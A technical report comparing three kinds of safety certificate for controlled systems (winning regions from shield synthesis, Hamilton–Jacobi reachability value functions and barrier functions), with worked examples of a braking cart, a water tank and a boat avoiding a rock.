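# Winning regions, reachability value functions and barrier functions as related safety certificates

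## What a safety certificate has to prove

A safety certificate is a set of states, or a function of the state, whose checkable properties prove that a system can avoid failure forever. Control engineers build certificates for cars, aircraft and robots, and computer scientists build them for programs and digital controllers. Both groups now also use them to safeguard learned controllers, whose behaviour is hard to verify directly. This report covers winning regions, value functions and barrier functions. These three kinds of certificate come from separate research traditions and use different mathematics, but all are used to work out from which states the system can still avoid failure and which actions keep it in those states.

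In this field, a safety property requires that bad things never happen, while a liveness property requires that good things eventually do. A car that never leaves its garage is safe in this sense, even though it is useless for travel. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this meaning of safety to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness.

### States, inputs and failures

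The state x of a system is a list of quantities, such as a vehicle's position and speed, that is enough to describe the system's present condition and predict its behaviour. The input u is what the controller can set at each moment, within the limits of the motors and brakes. The disturbance d is everything in the model that is outside the controller's control, and *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) includes wind, motor wear and modelling error in it. A model of the system is a rule f for how the state changes. In discrete time the next state is f(x, u, d), and in continuous time f(x, u, d) is the rate of change dx/dt.

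One can treat the disturbance as random and bound the probability of failure, or assume only that it stays within a known set D and require safety for every value in D. The certificates discussed here mostly take the second, worst-case view. Its guarantee is absolute, but only while the disturbance stays within D. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) give the example of a vehicle that must cope with crosswinds up to a specified maximum, where the proof does not cover stronger gusts (*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*). Hsu and colleagues defend the worst-case view for high-stakes systems, arguing that many dangerous events are rare, so a statistical assessment can miss them.

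The failure set F contains the states the system must never enter, and its complement is the constraint set. A constraint function l(x) is negative when x is in F and zero or positive when x is in the constraint set. A common choice for l(x) is the distance from x to the boundary of F, with a minus sign when x is inside F.

### The constraint set is not a safe set

A system can be unsafe before it fails, because failure may already be unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The drone has not crashed, so its state is still in the constraint set, but no command can prevent the crash. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, give a similar example of a car on a bend. If the steering angle is wrong for a fraction of a second, the car is still on the road, but it may already be in a state where it can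 no longer avoid leaving the road. The problem is hard because the harmful action happens before the failure is visible.

A cart on a straight track illustrates the gap. Let p be its position, v its speed and u its acceleration, which the controller can set anywhere between −1 and 1, with no disturbance. There is a wall at p = 10, so the constraint is p ≤ 10 and a natural constraint function is l = 10 − p.

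Suppose the cart moves towards the wall, so that v ≥ 0, and brakes as hard as it can, with u = −1. Its speed after a time t is v − t, so it stops at t = v. Meanwhile it covers a distance of v·v − v²/2 = v²/2. It therefore comes to rest at p + v²/2, and if

p + v²/2 ≤ 10,

it stops in time and can stay where it is for ever with u = 0. If the inequality fails, no other input helps. Whatever the controller does, the speed at time t is at least v − t, so at time v the cart has travelled at least v²/2 and has passed the wall. The inequality thus separates the states the controller can save from those it cannot.

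At p = 8 and v = 2 the sum is exactly 10, and the cart can stop just as it reaches the wall. At p = 8 and v = 3 the sum is 12.5, and even under full braking the cart hits the wall about 0.76 time units later, at a speed of about 2.24. The constraint function l depends only on position, so it equals 2, the distance to the wall, in both states and cannot distinguish them.

Hess and colleagues use the same cart with different numbers and apply the parabola to both positive and negative speeds. When v < 0, their formula leaves out some safe states, because a cart rolling away from the wall needs no stopping distance and is safe whenever p ≤ 10.

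### Control invariance and the largest safe set

From any state on the right side of the parabola, the controller can keep the cart on that side. A set S is control invariant if, from every state in S, some choice of inputs keeps the system in S forever. For continuous time without disturbances, *Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert, 2025) requires that each starting state in S have an input signal u(t) whose trajectory stays in S at all times t ≥ 0. In discrete time with disturbances, there must be a controller that keeps the state in S whatever disturbances from D occur. A control invariant set that contains no failure state is a safe set.

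The full-braking argument shows that the states with v ≥ 0 and p + v²/2 ≤ 10 form such a set. There are many smaller ones. One contains only the states where the cart is at rest, anywhere up to the wall. A cart kept in this set is safe but can never move. Another set adds the speed limit v ≤ 1, and a third has no speed limit but requires the cart to be able to stop by p = 8. Hsu and colleagues remark that it is usually easy to find some safe set but difficult to find one large enough to be useful.

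There is always a largest control invariant set, because any union of control invariant sets is also control invariant. Any state x in the union belongs to at least one of the sets, say S. Since S is control invariant, some input keeps the next state in S, and therefore in the union, whatever the disturbance. In continuous time without disturbances, the same proof works with an input signal in place of a single input.

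The union of all control invariant sets that avoid failure is itself control invariant and avoids failure, and it contains every other such set. Only one set can have these properties, since two of them would have to contain each other. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Saoud and Arcak, 2023) derives the unique maximal set in this way. Control theorists also call the maximal safe set the viability kernel.

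The maximal safe set contains every state from which some controller can avoid failure forever. Suppose a controller can do this from a state x, and consider the set of all states the system might visit from x with that controller, under any disturbance. The system never leaves this set while the controller is in use, and the set contains no failure state, so it is a safe set and lies inside the maximal one. For the cart, the maximal safe set is p + v²/2 ≤ 10 when v ≥ 0 and p ≤ 10 when v < 0.

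This result has two limits that matter in practice. First, the intersection of two control invariant sets, unlike their union, may not be control invariant. For example, a junction might have two exits, each leading to its own safe parking place. The junction together with either parking place is control invariant, but the junction alone, which is the intersection of those two sets, is not. Second, a largest set may not exist if the set must have a particular shape. Ellipsoids are popular because they are easy to compute with, but the union of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid. *Geometric control of algebraic systems* (2021) works through a planar example in which the maximal set is well defined but a maximal ellipsoid is not, so the choice among ellipsoids depends on the application.

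The maximal safe set also depends on the disturbances the controller faces. Saoud and Arcak note that a control invariant set stays control invariant if the controller gains inputs or the range of disturbances shrinks. Widening that range can shrink the maximal safe set, as the cart shows. If an outside push can add anything between −0.2 and 0.2 to the cart's acceleration, the controller can count on a deceleration of only 0.8. The stopping distance grows to v²/1.6, and the highest safe speed at p = 8 drops from 2 to about 1.79. Pushes of up to 2 can overpower the brakes in every state, so the maximal safe set is empty and no certificate can make the cart safe. When no safe action exists, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) advises lowering the safety requirement where possible.

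### From infinite time to a single step

Control invariance makes it possible to prove safety over infinitely many steps by checking a condition on a single step. Saoud and Arcak prove that in discrete time a set S within the constraint set is control invariant exactly when every state x in S has an input u such that f(x, u, d) lies in S for all disturbances d in D. If the first state is in S, the controller can therefore keep the next state in S and, by induction, every later state. Verifying the certificate requires confirming that S contains no failure state and that the one-step condition holds throughout S, but doesn't require simulating the system.

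Continuous time has no next step, so the test applies at a single instant. Here S is the set of states where a smooth function h is zero or positive, and the controller is fixed. A continuous trajectory cannot leave S without crossing the boundary, where h = 0. By Nagumo's theorem of 1942, the system stays in S forever if and only if dh/dt ≥ 0 at every boundary point. Wabersich and colleagues point out that the theorem has no general counterpart in discrete time, where a state can jump from well inside the set to well outside without touching the boundary.

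The theorem also requires that the gradient of h, its vector of slopes, is not zero on the boundary, because otherwise the inequality can hold even when a point leaves the set. For example, suppose a point moves to the right at constant speed, dx/dt = 1, and the set x ≤ 0 is described by h = −x³. The gradient of h is zero at x = 0, so dh/dt = −3x² is also zero there. The inequality therefore holds, but the point still crosses into x > 0.

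For the cart with v > 0, take h = 10 − p − v²/2. Since p changes at the rate v and v at the rate u, dh/dt = −v − vu = −v(1 + u). This must not be negative on the boundary, and the only admissible input that satisfies the condition is full braking, u = −1, which makes the derivative exactly zero. So h passes the test. The constraint function l = 10 − p fails it because its derivative is −v, which does not depend on u. A cart at the wall with positive speed therefore violates the condition whatever the controller does.

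Certifying safety can take a lot of work even when the test is short. Somebody has to find the set or function first, and for a complicated machine the test must hold at a great many states. Hess and colleagues warn that certifying a safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller it was meant to supervise. The proof also depends on the accuracy of the model f and the bounds on d.

### Safety filters and the three certificates

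Once a certificate exists, an engineer can use it in a safety filter while the system runs. The filter sits between the controller and the machine, and it either passes on each proposed action or changes it to keep the system in a safe set. The controller then does not have to account for safety itself. Könighofer and colleagues explain the appeal for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trying out actions. Some of those actions may be dangerous, and penalties do not guarantee that the agent will avoid them, even after training.

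Suppose the cart's controller ignores the wall and proposes u = 0 at a speed of 2. A filter that uses the maximal safe set lets the cart coast to p = 8, then brakes fully so that it stops at the wall. A filter that uses the more cautious set, which requires a stop by p = 8, starts braking at p = 6. Both filters are provably safe, but the second keeps the cart from using the last two units of track. The size of the safe set therefore affects how much a filter restricts the controller. Hsu and colleagues prove that the maximal set permits a filter that overrides an action only when the action would make a later failure unavoidable.

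A winning region is the set of states from which an agent can win a finite game against its environment. The idea grew out of reactive synthesis, the problem of constructing a correct program from its specification, which Church posed in 1957 and Büchi and Landweber solved in 1969, according to *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025). A value function records the worst margin l that the system will meet under the best control. Value functions go back to differential games, which Rufus Isaacs began to study at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s as a theory of military pursuit and evasion, according to *Reach-Avoid Differential Games Based on Invariant Generation* (2018). A barrier function is one that some input can always keep from falling too fast. According to Ames and colleagues, barrier functions combine Nagumo's boundary test with the method of Lyapunov functions, which control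 theorists use to prove that a system settles at a target.

The three approaches differ in how much work the engineer must do. Hirsch and colleagues call reachability constructive, because choosing what to measure along a trajectory determines a unique value function. A winning region is also constructive, and for a finite game an algorithm can compute it by working backwards from the failure states. Barrier functions are non-constructive, because one system may have many and no standard procedure produces one with the guarantees an engineer wants.

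## Winning regions computed by shield synthesis

A shield is a safety filter that an algorithm computes from a finite game between an agent and its environment. Roderick Bloem and others introduced shields in 2015, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to reinforcement learning. In the 2017 construction, an engineer translates the safety requirement into an automaton and combines it with a finite model of the environment to form a two-player game. Solving the game gives the winning region. Because the game treats the environment as an opponent, this region accounts for worst-case disturbances.

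### From a written requirement to a game

The requirement is a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Its operators include G, which means "at every step", and X, which means "at the next step". For example, G(level < 100) requires the water in a tank to stay below 100 litres forever. A formula is a safety specification if every sequence that violates it reaches a point, after finitely many steps, from which no continuation can satisfy it. "The tank never overflows" is a safety specification because an overflow happens at a definite step. "The tank is eventually full" is not one, since the tank might still fill up after any finite wait.

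Alshiekh and colleagues work through the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear on the valve, the controller must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. For closing the valve, this rule reads

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

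If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must also be closed in the two seconds after that.

Known algorithms translate such a specification into a safety automaton, which has a finite set of states and a rule for moving between them after each observation and action. A sequence satisfies the specification as long as the automaton never enters its error state. For the tank, the automaton's state records the valve setting and how many more seconds the controller must keep it.

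The engineer also needs a second automaton, called the abstraction, that describes what the environment can do. It can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must accept every sequence of observations that the real environment can produce. For instance, when the valve is open, it must allow the level to stay the same or rise by up to 2 litres in a second. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) recommends keeping only the features of the environment that matter for safety and replacing probabilities with an adversary's choices, but warns that building such a model can still take considerable effort.

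Each state of the game consists of one state from each automaton. In each round the environment chooses an observation, the agent chooses an action, and both automata move. The agent loses if the specification automaton enters its error state. If the environment first does something the abstraction rules out, the agent wins immediately. Without this convention, the environment could win with impossible moves, such as filling the tank instantly. But the convention limits the proof to environments that conform to the abstraction.

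The game state includes the specification automaton's state because the physical state alone may not determine whether the agent can still win. Suppose the tank holds 97 litres and the valve is open. The tank is safe if the controller can close the valve now, but if the valve must stay open for two more seconds, 4 more litres may flow in and the tank may overflow. Similarly, suppose we add a rule that the cart from the previous section cannot brake in the second after accelerating. At p = 8 and v = 2, a cart that was coasting can still stop at the wall, but one that has just accelerated cannot brake in time. With the automaton's state included, the agent needs no other record of the past.

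The tank game has 602 states after Alshiekh and colleagues merge all failed states into one and all states the agent wins by the convention into another. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could raise the level from 93 to 99, the highest safe level in the model. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since three seconds of outflow could lower it from there to 1. Solving the game produces both thresholds, which are not in the specification.

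### The predecessor iteration

The algorithm for solving a safety game applies the one-step test for control invariance over and over. For a set of states S, the controllable predecessor Cpre(S) is the set of states from which the agent can force the next state to lie in S:

Cpre(S) = {x : there is an input u such that f(x, u, d) is in S for every d in D}.

In this version the agent acts before it knows the disturbance. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent sees the environment's move first, so the condition is that, for every observation, some action leads into S. This may let the agent win from more states.

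The iteration starts with the set W₀ of all states that are not failures, and each round keeps only the states from which the agent can force the next state to remain in the current set:

Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ ∩ Cpre(Wₖ).

The computation stops when a round removes no states. The set Wₖ contains exactly the states from which the agent can avoid failure for at least k more steps.

The cart becomes a finite game if time advances in steps of one second. Positions are multiples of half a metre from 0 to 10, speeds are 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres per second, and the input u is −1, 0 or 1, as long as the speed stays in its range. With constant acceleration during each step, the next position is p + v + u/2 and the next speed is v + u, so the cart always lands on the grid. This gives 21 × 4 = 84 states, plus a single failure state for all positions beyond the wall. There is no disturbance, and checking the requirement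 p ≤ 10 requires no memory of earlier states.

At a given speed, a cart farther from the wall is at least as safe as a nearer one. The largest safe position at each of the four speeds therefore determines each set Wₖ.

| Round | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | States removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
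| 3 | 10 | 9.5 | 8 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.5 | 8 | 5.5 | 0 |

Braking is the best action in every row except at speed 0, where the cart stays put. A cart that brakes from speed 2 moves 1.5 metres during the step. In the first round it only has to end the step at 10 or less, so the limit for speed 2 is 8.5. But it ends the step at speed 1, and the first round lowered the limit for that speed to 9.5, so the second round lowers the limit for speed 2 to 8. One round later, this change lowers the limit for speed 3 from 6 to 5.5. The winning region contains 70 of the 84 states. Its limits equal 10 − v²/2, which exactly matches the parabola of the continuous cart, though the match need not be exact on other grids.

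A disturbance makes the region smaller. Suppose the track is slippery, and whenever the cart begins a step at positive speed, the environment may carry it an extra half metre. The same iteration then ends with limits of 10, 9, 7 and 4. Braking from speed 3 takes three seconds, and the cart can slide an extra half metre in each, so the limit at that speed falls by 1.5 metres.

### Why the iteration stops, and what it costs

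Every round except the last removes at least one state, so in a game with |V| states, at most |V| rounds remove any. *Games on Graphs* (2024) gives the same bound for the dual computation, which starts from a target set and repeatedly adds states from which a player can force a visit to it. The resulting set is called an attractor. When the target is the set of failure states and the environment is the attacking player, the attractor contains exactly the states that the winning-region iteration removes. The environment can force a failure from each of these states, so every state in the game is winning for one of the two players.

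When the iteration stops at a set W, every state in W has an input that keeps the next state in W. W is therefore control invariant, and it contains no failure state. To show that W is the largest such set, let S be any control invariant set without failure states. Then S lies inside W₀. If S lies inside Wₖ, an input that keeps the next state in S also keeps it in Wₖ, so no state of S is removed in the next round. By induction, S lies inside every Wₖ and therefore inside W, so the winning region W is the maximal safe set of the finite game.

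A simple program rechecks every transition in each round. A faster one keeps a count, for each state where the agent moves, of the moves that still lead into the current set. When it removes a state, it updates only the counts of that state's predecessors, and it removes any predecessor whose count falls to zero. It removes a state where the environment moves as soon as one move from that state leads out of the set. The program then handles each transition once. In line with this, *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* gives the running time for solving a safety game as O(|E|), where |E| is the number of transitions.

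For comparison, *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) gives O(|V|·|E|) when the agent must instead visit a target set infinitely often.

The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) models two cars approaching a crossing, each moving by the same kind of rule as the cart. With 51 positions and 21 speeds per car, one car has 1,071 states, two have about 1.15 million, and three would have over 1.2 billion.

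Delayed observations add further states, because the game state must also contain the actions whose effects the agent has not yet seen. With three actions to choose from, each step of delay can triple the number of states. Computing the shield for the two cars took 13 seconds with a delay of one step (half a second) and 167 seconds with a delay of three steps, even though the algorithm discards losing states before it lengthens the delay.

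One remedy is to split the game. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, study a line of cars in which each car has its own shield and observes only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Without further assumptions, most of the cars have no such shield, because a car cannot prevent the one behind from hitting it. Each car's shield therefore assumes that the car behind will not hit it, and the shield of the car behind guarantees this. In their case studies, splitting the problem this way cut the computation time from hours to seconds.

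### The maximally permissive strategy

The winning region also determines which actions are safe. In a state x of W, the maximally permissive strategy allows every action that keeps the next state in W:

σ(x) = {u : f(x, u, d) is in W for every d in D}.

At p = 5 and v = 2, braking takes the cart to 6.5 at speed 1, where the limit is 9.5. Coasting takes it to 7 at speed 2, where the limit is 8. Accelerating takes it to 7.5 at speed 3, which is over the limit of 5.5. The strategy therefore allows u = 0 and u = −1 and forbids u = 1. After accelerating, the cart would still be well short of the wall, but it could no longer stop in time. Even under full braking, it would be at 10 with speed 2 after one second and at 11.5 after two. On the slippery track, coasting is also forbidden at p = 5 and v = 2, because the cart might slide to 7.5 and the limit for speed 2 on that track is 7.

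A strategy in this sense may allow several actions at each step, and it is winning if the agent avoids failure whichever allowed actions it takes. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz prove in *Permissive strategies* that every safety game has a winning strategy that allows all the behaviour any other winning strategy allows, and that this strategy needs no memory. The strategy σ is winning because every state in W has at least one allowed action and no allowed action leads out of W. No winning strategy can allow more, because outside W the environment can force a failure. Brorholt and colleagues describe the same object as the union of all shields, which allows an action if at least one shield allows it.

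Alshiekh and colleagues use a different argument to show that their shield blocks no more than it must. If the shield blocks an action, the environment can force a violation after that action using only moves that the abstraction permits. One can then construct an environment that fits everything the agent has observed so far and gives all of those moves positive probability. If the agent took the blocked action in this environment, a violation would follow with positive probability, whatever the agent did next. The abstraction does not rule out this environment, so a shield based only on the abstraction has to block the action.

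Some of the actions a shield blocks would have turned out to be safe. In one state of the tank game, the shield forbids closing the valve, although the tank runs dry only if water flows out. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) shows that an earlier definition of minimal interference overlooked such cases, because it required shields to allow runs that leave the winning region and stay safe by luck. The thesis instead defines a shield as minimally correct if it is safe and intervenes only where every other safe shield would too. The maximally permissive strategy yields such a shield.

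### Goals and failure probabilities

A maximally permissive strategy may not exist if the agent also has to reach a goal. Suppose the cart stands at p = 0 and must eventually reach the wall without hitting it. A strategy that lets it wait up to ten seconds before driving off is winning, but one that allows eleven seconds is also winning and permits more. No finite limit is the largest, and a strategy without a limit would let the cart wait forever and never reach the wall. Cano Córdoba gives a smaller example, in which an agent can choose between a and b and must choose a at least once. Any correct shield must at some point overrule an agent that keeps choosing b, even if the agent was about to choose a.

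The reason is that a strategy that allows every finite beginning of an infinite run also allows the whole run, as Bernet and colleagues point out. This is harmless in a safety game, because every losing run fails after finitely many steps. But a run that loses by never reaching its goal does not fail at any particular step. Bernet and colleagues also prove a converse, that any game with a most permissive winning strategy can be relabelled as a safety game in which the same strategy is the most permissive.

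Researchers have proposed several substitutes. Bernet and colleagues construct a strategy with finite memory that includes the behaviour of every memoryless winning strategy. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, 2011) attach a penalty to each blocked move and look for a winning strategy with the lowest average penalty, which exists whenever the agent can win. Carr, Junges and colleagues (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, 2022) propose a shield that blocks only actions after which the agent could no longer be sure of reaching the goal safely. The shield cannot make the agent go to the goal, but they prove that the agent will arrive with probability one if it keeps trying every allowed action in the states it keeps returning to. They give no limit on how long this takes.

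A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to an unavoidable failure, however unlikely, so where small risks are everywhere it may block almost everything. An engineer might therefore accept some bound on the total probability of failure, say 0.5. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for such a bound, a shield that is both safe and maximally permissive may not exist.

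Their counterexample has five states. From the start, the agent moves to a left or a right state with equal probability, and in each it can choose a safe action or a fatal one that leads to certain failure. An agent that takes the fatal action only on the left, or only on the right, fails with probability 0.5, which is within the allowed bound. A shield that never interferes with either of these agents must allow the fatal action in both states, but then a third agent can take it in both and fail with certainty. The shield observes only the path the agent takes, so on the left it has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. With a bound of zero the conflict disappears, because neither fatal action is acceptable on any path.

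Limiting the risk of each action separately does not keep the total probability of failure within a bound. Cano Córdoba analyses a shield that allows an action if the best possible chance of staying safe afterwards is at least a fraction λ of the best chance available in that state. Suppose λ is 0.9 and an action causes failure with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns the agent to the same state. The shield allows this action every time, so an agent that always repeats it fails within ten attempts with probability about 0.65 and eventually fails with probability one. Heck and colleagues instead consider shields that keep the total probability within the bound and would exceed it if they were any more permissive. A model usually has many such shields. In the five-state example, one allows the fatal action on the left and another allows it on the right. Heck and colleagues give no algorithm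 that computes such a shield directly. The shields they construct always respect the bound and become more permissive as they use more records of the agent's behaviour, converging towards one that cannot be extended.

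## Hamilton–Jacobi reachability value functions

A winning region shows only whether the agent can avoid failure, while a reachability value function V also measures the margin. For each state, V gives the smallest value of l that the system reaches when the controller tries to maximize that value and the disturbance tries to minimize it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as turning a "game of kind", which one side wins or loses, into a "game of degree", which has a score. The sign of V still shows which side wins. States and time can both be continuous, so a grid is needed only to approximate V numerically.

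### The smallest margin under best play

By convention, the clock starts at some time t ≤ 0 and stops at time 0, so the horizon has length −t. A control signal and a disturbance signal together determine a trajectory x(s), and its score is the smallest value that l takes along it. The controller tries to raise the score and the disturbance tries to lower it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, define

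V(x, t) = min over ξ of max over u(·) of min over t ≤ s ≤ 0 of l(x(s)).

Here ξ is a strategy, a rule that maps each control signal to a disturbance signal. The strategy must be non-anticipative, meaning that if two control signals agree up to some time, the resulting disturbance signals also agree up to that time. The disturbance can therefore react to past and present control but not future control.

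The outcome of the game can depend on which player reacts to the other. Suppose x changes at the rate u·d, where the control u and the disturbance d are each −1 or 1, and the system fails when x < 0. If the disturbance reacts to u, it always takes the opposite sign, so x falls whatever the controller does. If the controller reacts to d instead, it matches the sign and x rises. For a cart with an outside push, the order does not affect V, because the push simply adds to the acceleration.

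Bansal and colleagues explain that the rule letting the disturbance respond to the control also covers wind, which does not react to the controller, because one of the possible gusts will happen to be the worst for the chosen control. In other problems, the disturbance represents a decision-maker. In their example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, the disturbance is the second aircraft's steering.

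### Safe sets and backward reachable tubes

If V(x, t) > 0, then for every disturbance strategy the controller has a response that keeps l positive until time 0. If V(x, t) < 0, some disturbance strategy drives l below zero whatever the controller does. Choi and colleagues therefore identify the maximal safe set for the horizon as the set of states where V(x, t) ≥ 0. The other states form the backward reachable tube of the failure set, which is the set of states from which the disturbance can force a failure within the horizon.

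Bansal and colleagues distinguish this tube from the backward reachable set, which depends only on where the system is at the end of the horizon. The cart at p = 8 and v = 3 shows why safety requires the tube. Under full braking, the cart in the model passes through the wall, turns round at p = 12.5 and returns to p = 8 after 6 time units. With a horizon of 6, this state is outside the backward reachable set because the cart can end up on the safe side of the wall, but it is inside the tube because the cart has to go through the wall first.

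At p = 8 and v = 2, where V = 0, the cart stops exactly at the wall. The state is safe because l = 0 still satisfies the constraint. But a disturbance that reacts to the control may be able to push a system slightly over such a boundary. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, therefore call a set robustly control invariant if the controller can keep the system within any chosen distance ε > 0 of the set for any finite time. The maximal safe set is invariant in this slightly weaker sense.

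Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the stricter case in which reaching l = 0 counts as failure. They prove that the safe set is then exactly the set where V > 0, if the velocities the disturbance can produce form a convex set. The standard theorem (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) omits this condition.

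The counterexample from Hirsch and colleagues is a point in the plane that must not touch the origin. One coordinate advances steadily and reaches zero at time 0. The other starts at zero and changes at the rate u + d, where the control u can be anything between −1 and 1 but the disturbance d must be either −1 or 1. By switching quickly between its two values, the disturbance can bring the point arbitrarily close to the origin, so V = 0. But d is never zero, so if the controller waits with u = 0, the point must drift slightly to one side. The controller then pushes in that direction from then on. The disturbance can stop the drift but not reverse it, so the point misses the origin. Hirsch and colleagues add that such cases are of no immediate concern to practitioners, and an engineer can avoid them by keeping V slightly above zero.

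For the cart, one can write V down. When v ≥ 0, full braking gives the best margin, so over a horizon of length T,

The value function is V = 10 − p − vT + T²/2 if T < v, and V = 10 − p − v²/2 if T ≥ v.

When v < 0, the cart can keep rolling away from the wall, so its margin is smallest now and V = 10 − p.

At p = 8 and v = 3, V is 0.625 for a horizon of 0.5, −0.5 for a horizon of 1, and −2.5 for any horizon of 3 or more. A longer horizon can lower V but never raise it, so the safe set shrinks as the horizon grows, just as the sets Wₖ did in the finite game. For speeds up to 3, V no longer changes once the horizon T reaches 3.

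The infinite-horizon value function is the limit of V as the horizon grows. Choi and colleagues show that, without disturbances, the states where this function is at least zero form the maximal safe set. For the cart, this is the same parabola as before. At p = 2 and v = 2, l is 8 but V is 6, because the cart needs two units of track to stop. With the outside push of up to 0.2 considered earlier, V falls to 5.5.

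### The variational inequality

An engineer rarely has a formula for V, and checking every control signal against every strategy is impossible. Dynamic programming replaces that search with a condition on V at each state. Split the horizon after a short time δ. The smallest margin over the whole horizon is either the smallest margin during the first δ or the smallest margin after it, whichever is lower. Once δ has passed, the system is in a new state, and the best it can still achieve is the value of that state. Hence

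V(x, t) = min over ξ of max over u(·) of min{ smallest l(x(s)) for t ≤ s ≤ t + δ, V(x(t + δ), t + δ) }.

When δ is small, the smallest margin during the first δ is close to l(x), and V(x(t + δ), t + δ) is close to V(x, t) + δ(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x, u, d)), where ∇V is the gradient of V. Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides leaves the smaller of l − V and δ times a rate of change. Dividing that rate by the factor δ does not affect whether the minimum is zero, so in the limit

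0 = min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d) },

with V(x, 0) = l(x). This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality, and the expression with the maximum and minimum over inputs is the Hamiltonian.

l − V cannot be negative, because the smallest margin over the horizon includes the present one. The other expression is the rate at which V changes when both sides play optimally. It cannot be negative either, so the controller can always keep V from falling. In every state, at least one of the two expressions is zero. If V < l, the smallest margin occurs later, and V stays constant under optimal play until then. If V = l, the present margin is the smallest, and V may rise as the system moves away from this state.

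For the infinite-horizon cart, when v > 0, V is less than l and equals the function h that passed Nagumo's test. V changes at the rate −v(1 + u), which is at most zero and equals zero under full braking, as the inequality requires. When v < 0, V equals l and rises at the rate −v for every u.

Variants of the inequality cover other tasks. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (2014) adds a second bound on V for systems that must reach a target while avoiding obstacles. Allowing the target and obstacles to move does not significantly increase the computation required.

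### Kinks and viscosity solutions

The derivation assumed that V has a gradient everywhere, which is usually false. For example, a boat might move forward at speed 1 towards a round rock of radius 1 and be able to steer sideways at speeds up to 1. If the rock's centre is a distance a ahead and s to the side, a smooth constraint function is l = a² + s² − 1. The best control is to steer away from the rock at full speed, which gives V = (a + |s|)²/2 − 1 when |s| ≤ a and the horizon is long enough to pass the rock. When the rock is straight ahead, passing it on either side is equally good, and the slope of V in s jumps from −a to a at s = 0.

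Kinks like this are common because V is the best value over several options, and its slope can jump where the best option changes. The cart is an exception because it has only one way to stop, and its two formulas for V have equal slopes where they meet at v = 0.

If the equation only has to hold where the gradient exists, it can have many solutions. For example, suppose a function on the interval from −1 to 1 must be zero at both ends and have a slope of 1 or −1 wherever it has one. The distance to the nearest end, 1 − |x|, meets these conditions, but so does any zigzag with those slopes and endpoint values. A viscosity solution must also satisfy a test at its kinks, which rules out the unwanted functions.

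The test uses smooth functions that touch V at a single point. Suppose a smooth function φ equals V at that point and lies on or above V nearby. When the slopes of φ replace those of V in the variational inequality, both l − V and the rate of change must be at least zero. The controller can keep V from falling, so φ, which lies on or above V, cannot fall either. If φ instead touches V from below, at least one of the two expressions must be zero or negative. Where V < l, V cannot rise under best play, so φ cannot rise either. Where V is smooth, φ has the same slopes as V at the point where they touch, and the two conditions together give the original equation.

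In the boat example with the rock straight ahead, no smooth function can touch the upward-opening kink from above, but one can touch it from below with any slope q with respect to s between −a and a. The rate of change is then −a + |q|, which is at most zero, so V passes the test.

Choi and colleagues prove that the finite-horizon V is continuous, with bounded slopes, and is the only viscosity solution that equals l at time 0. In their 2023 article, they warn that continuity and uniqueness can both fail over an infinite horizon. Suppose dx/dt = x and the system fails when x > 1. If it starts at x = 0, it never moves and the margin stays at 1, but if it starts at any x > 0, it eventually fails, so V jumps at zero. Uniqueness fails because the infinite-horizon equation has no time derivative, so any constant below the smallest value of l also solves it. Engineers can instead lengthen a finite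 horizon until V stops changing, or discount the payoff over time. Discounting restores continuity and uniqueness but changes V.

### Computing V on a grid

The standard method stores V on a grid and works backwards from time 0. The solver in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) first sets V = l at every grid point. In each step, it estimates the slopes of V from neighbouring points, finds the best control and the worst disturbance for those slopes, and computes the Hamiltonian, adding some artificial smoothing to keep the calculation stable. It then moves time back by a step short enough that information travels at most three quarters of a cell. At each point it keeps the smaller of the old and new values, since a longer horizon can never raise the smallest margin.

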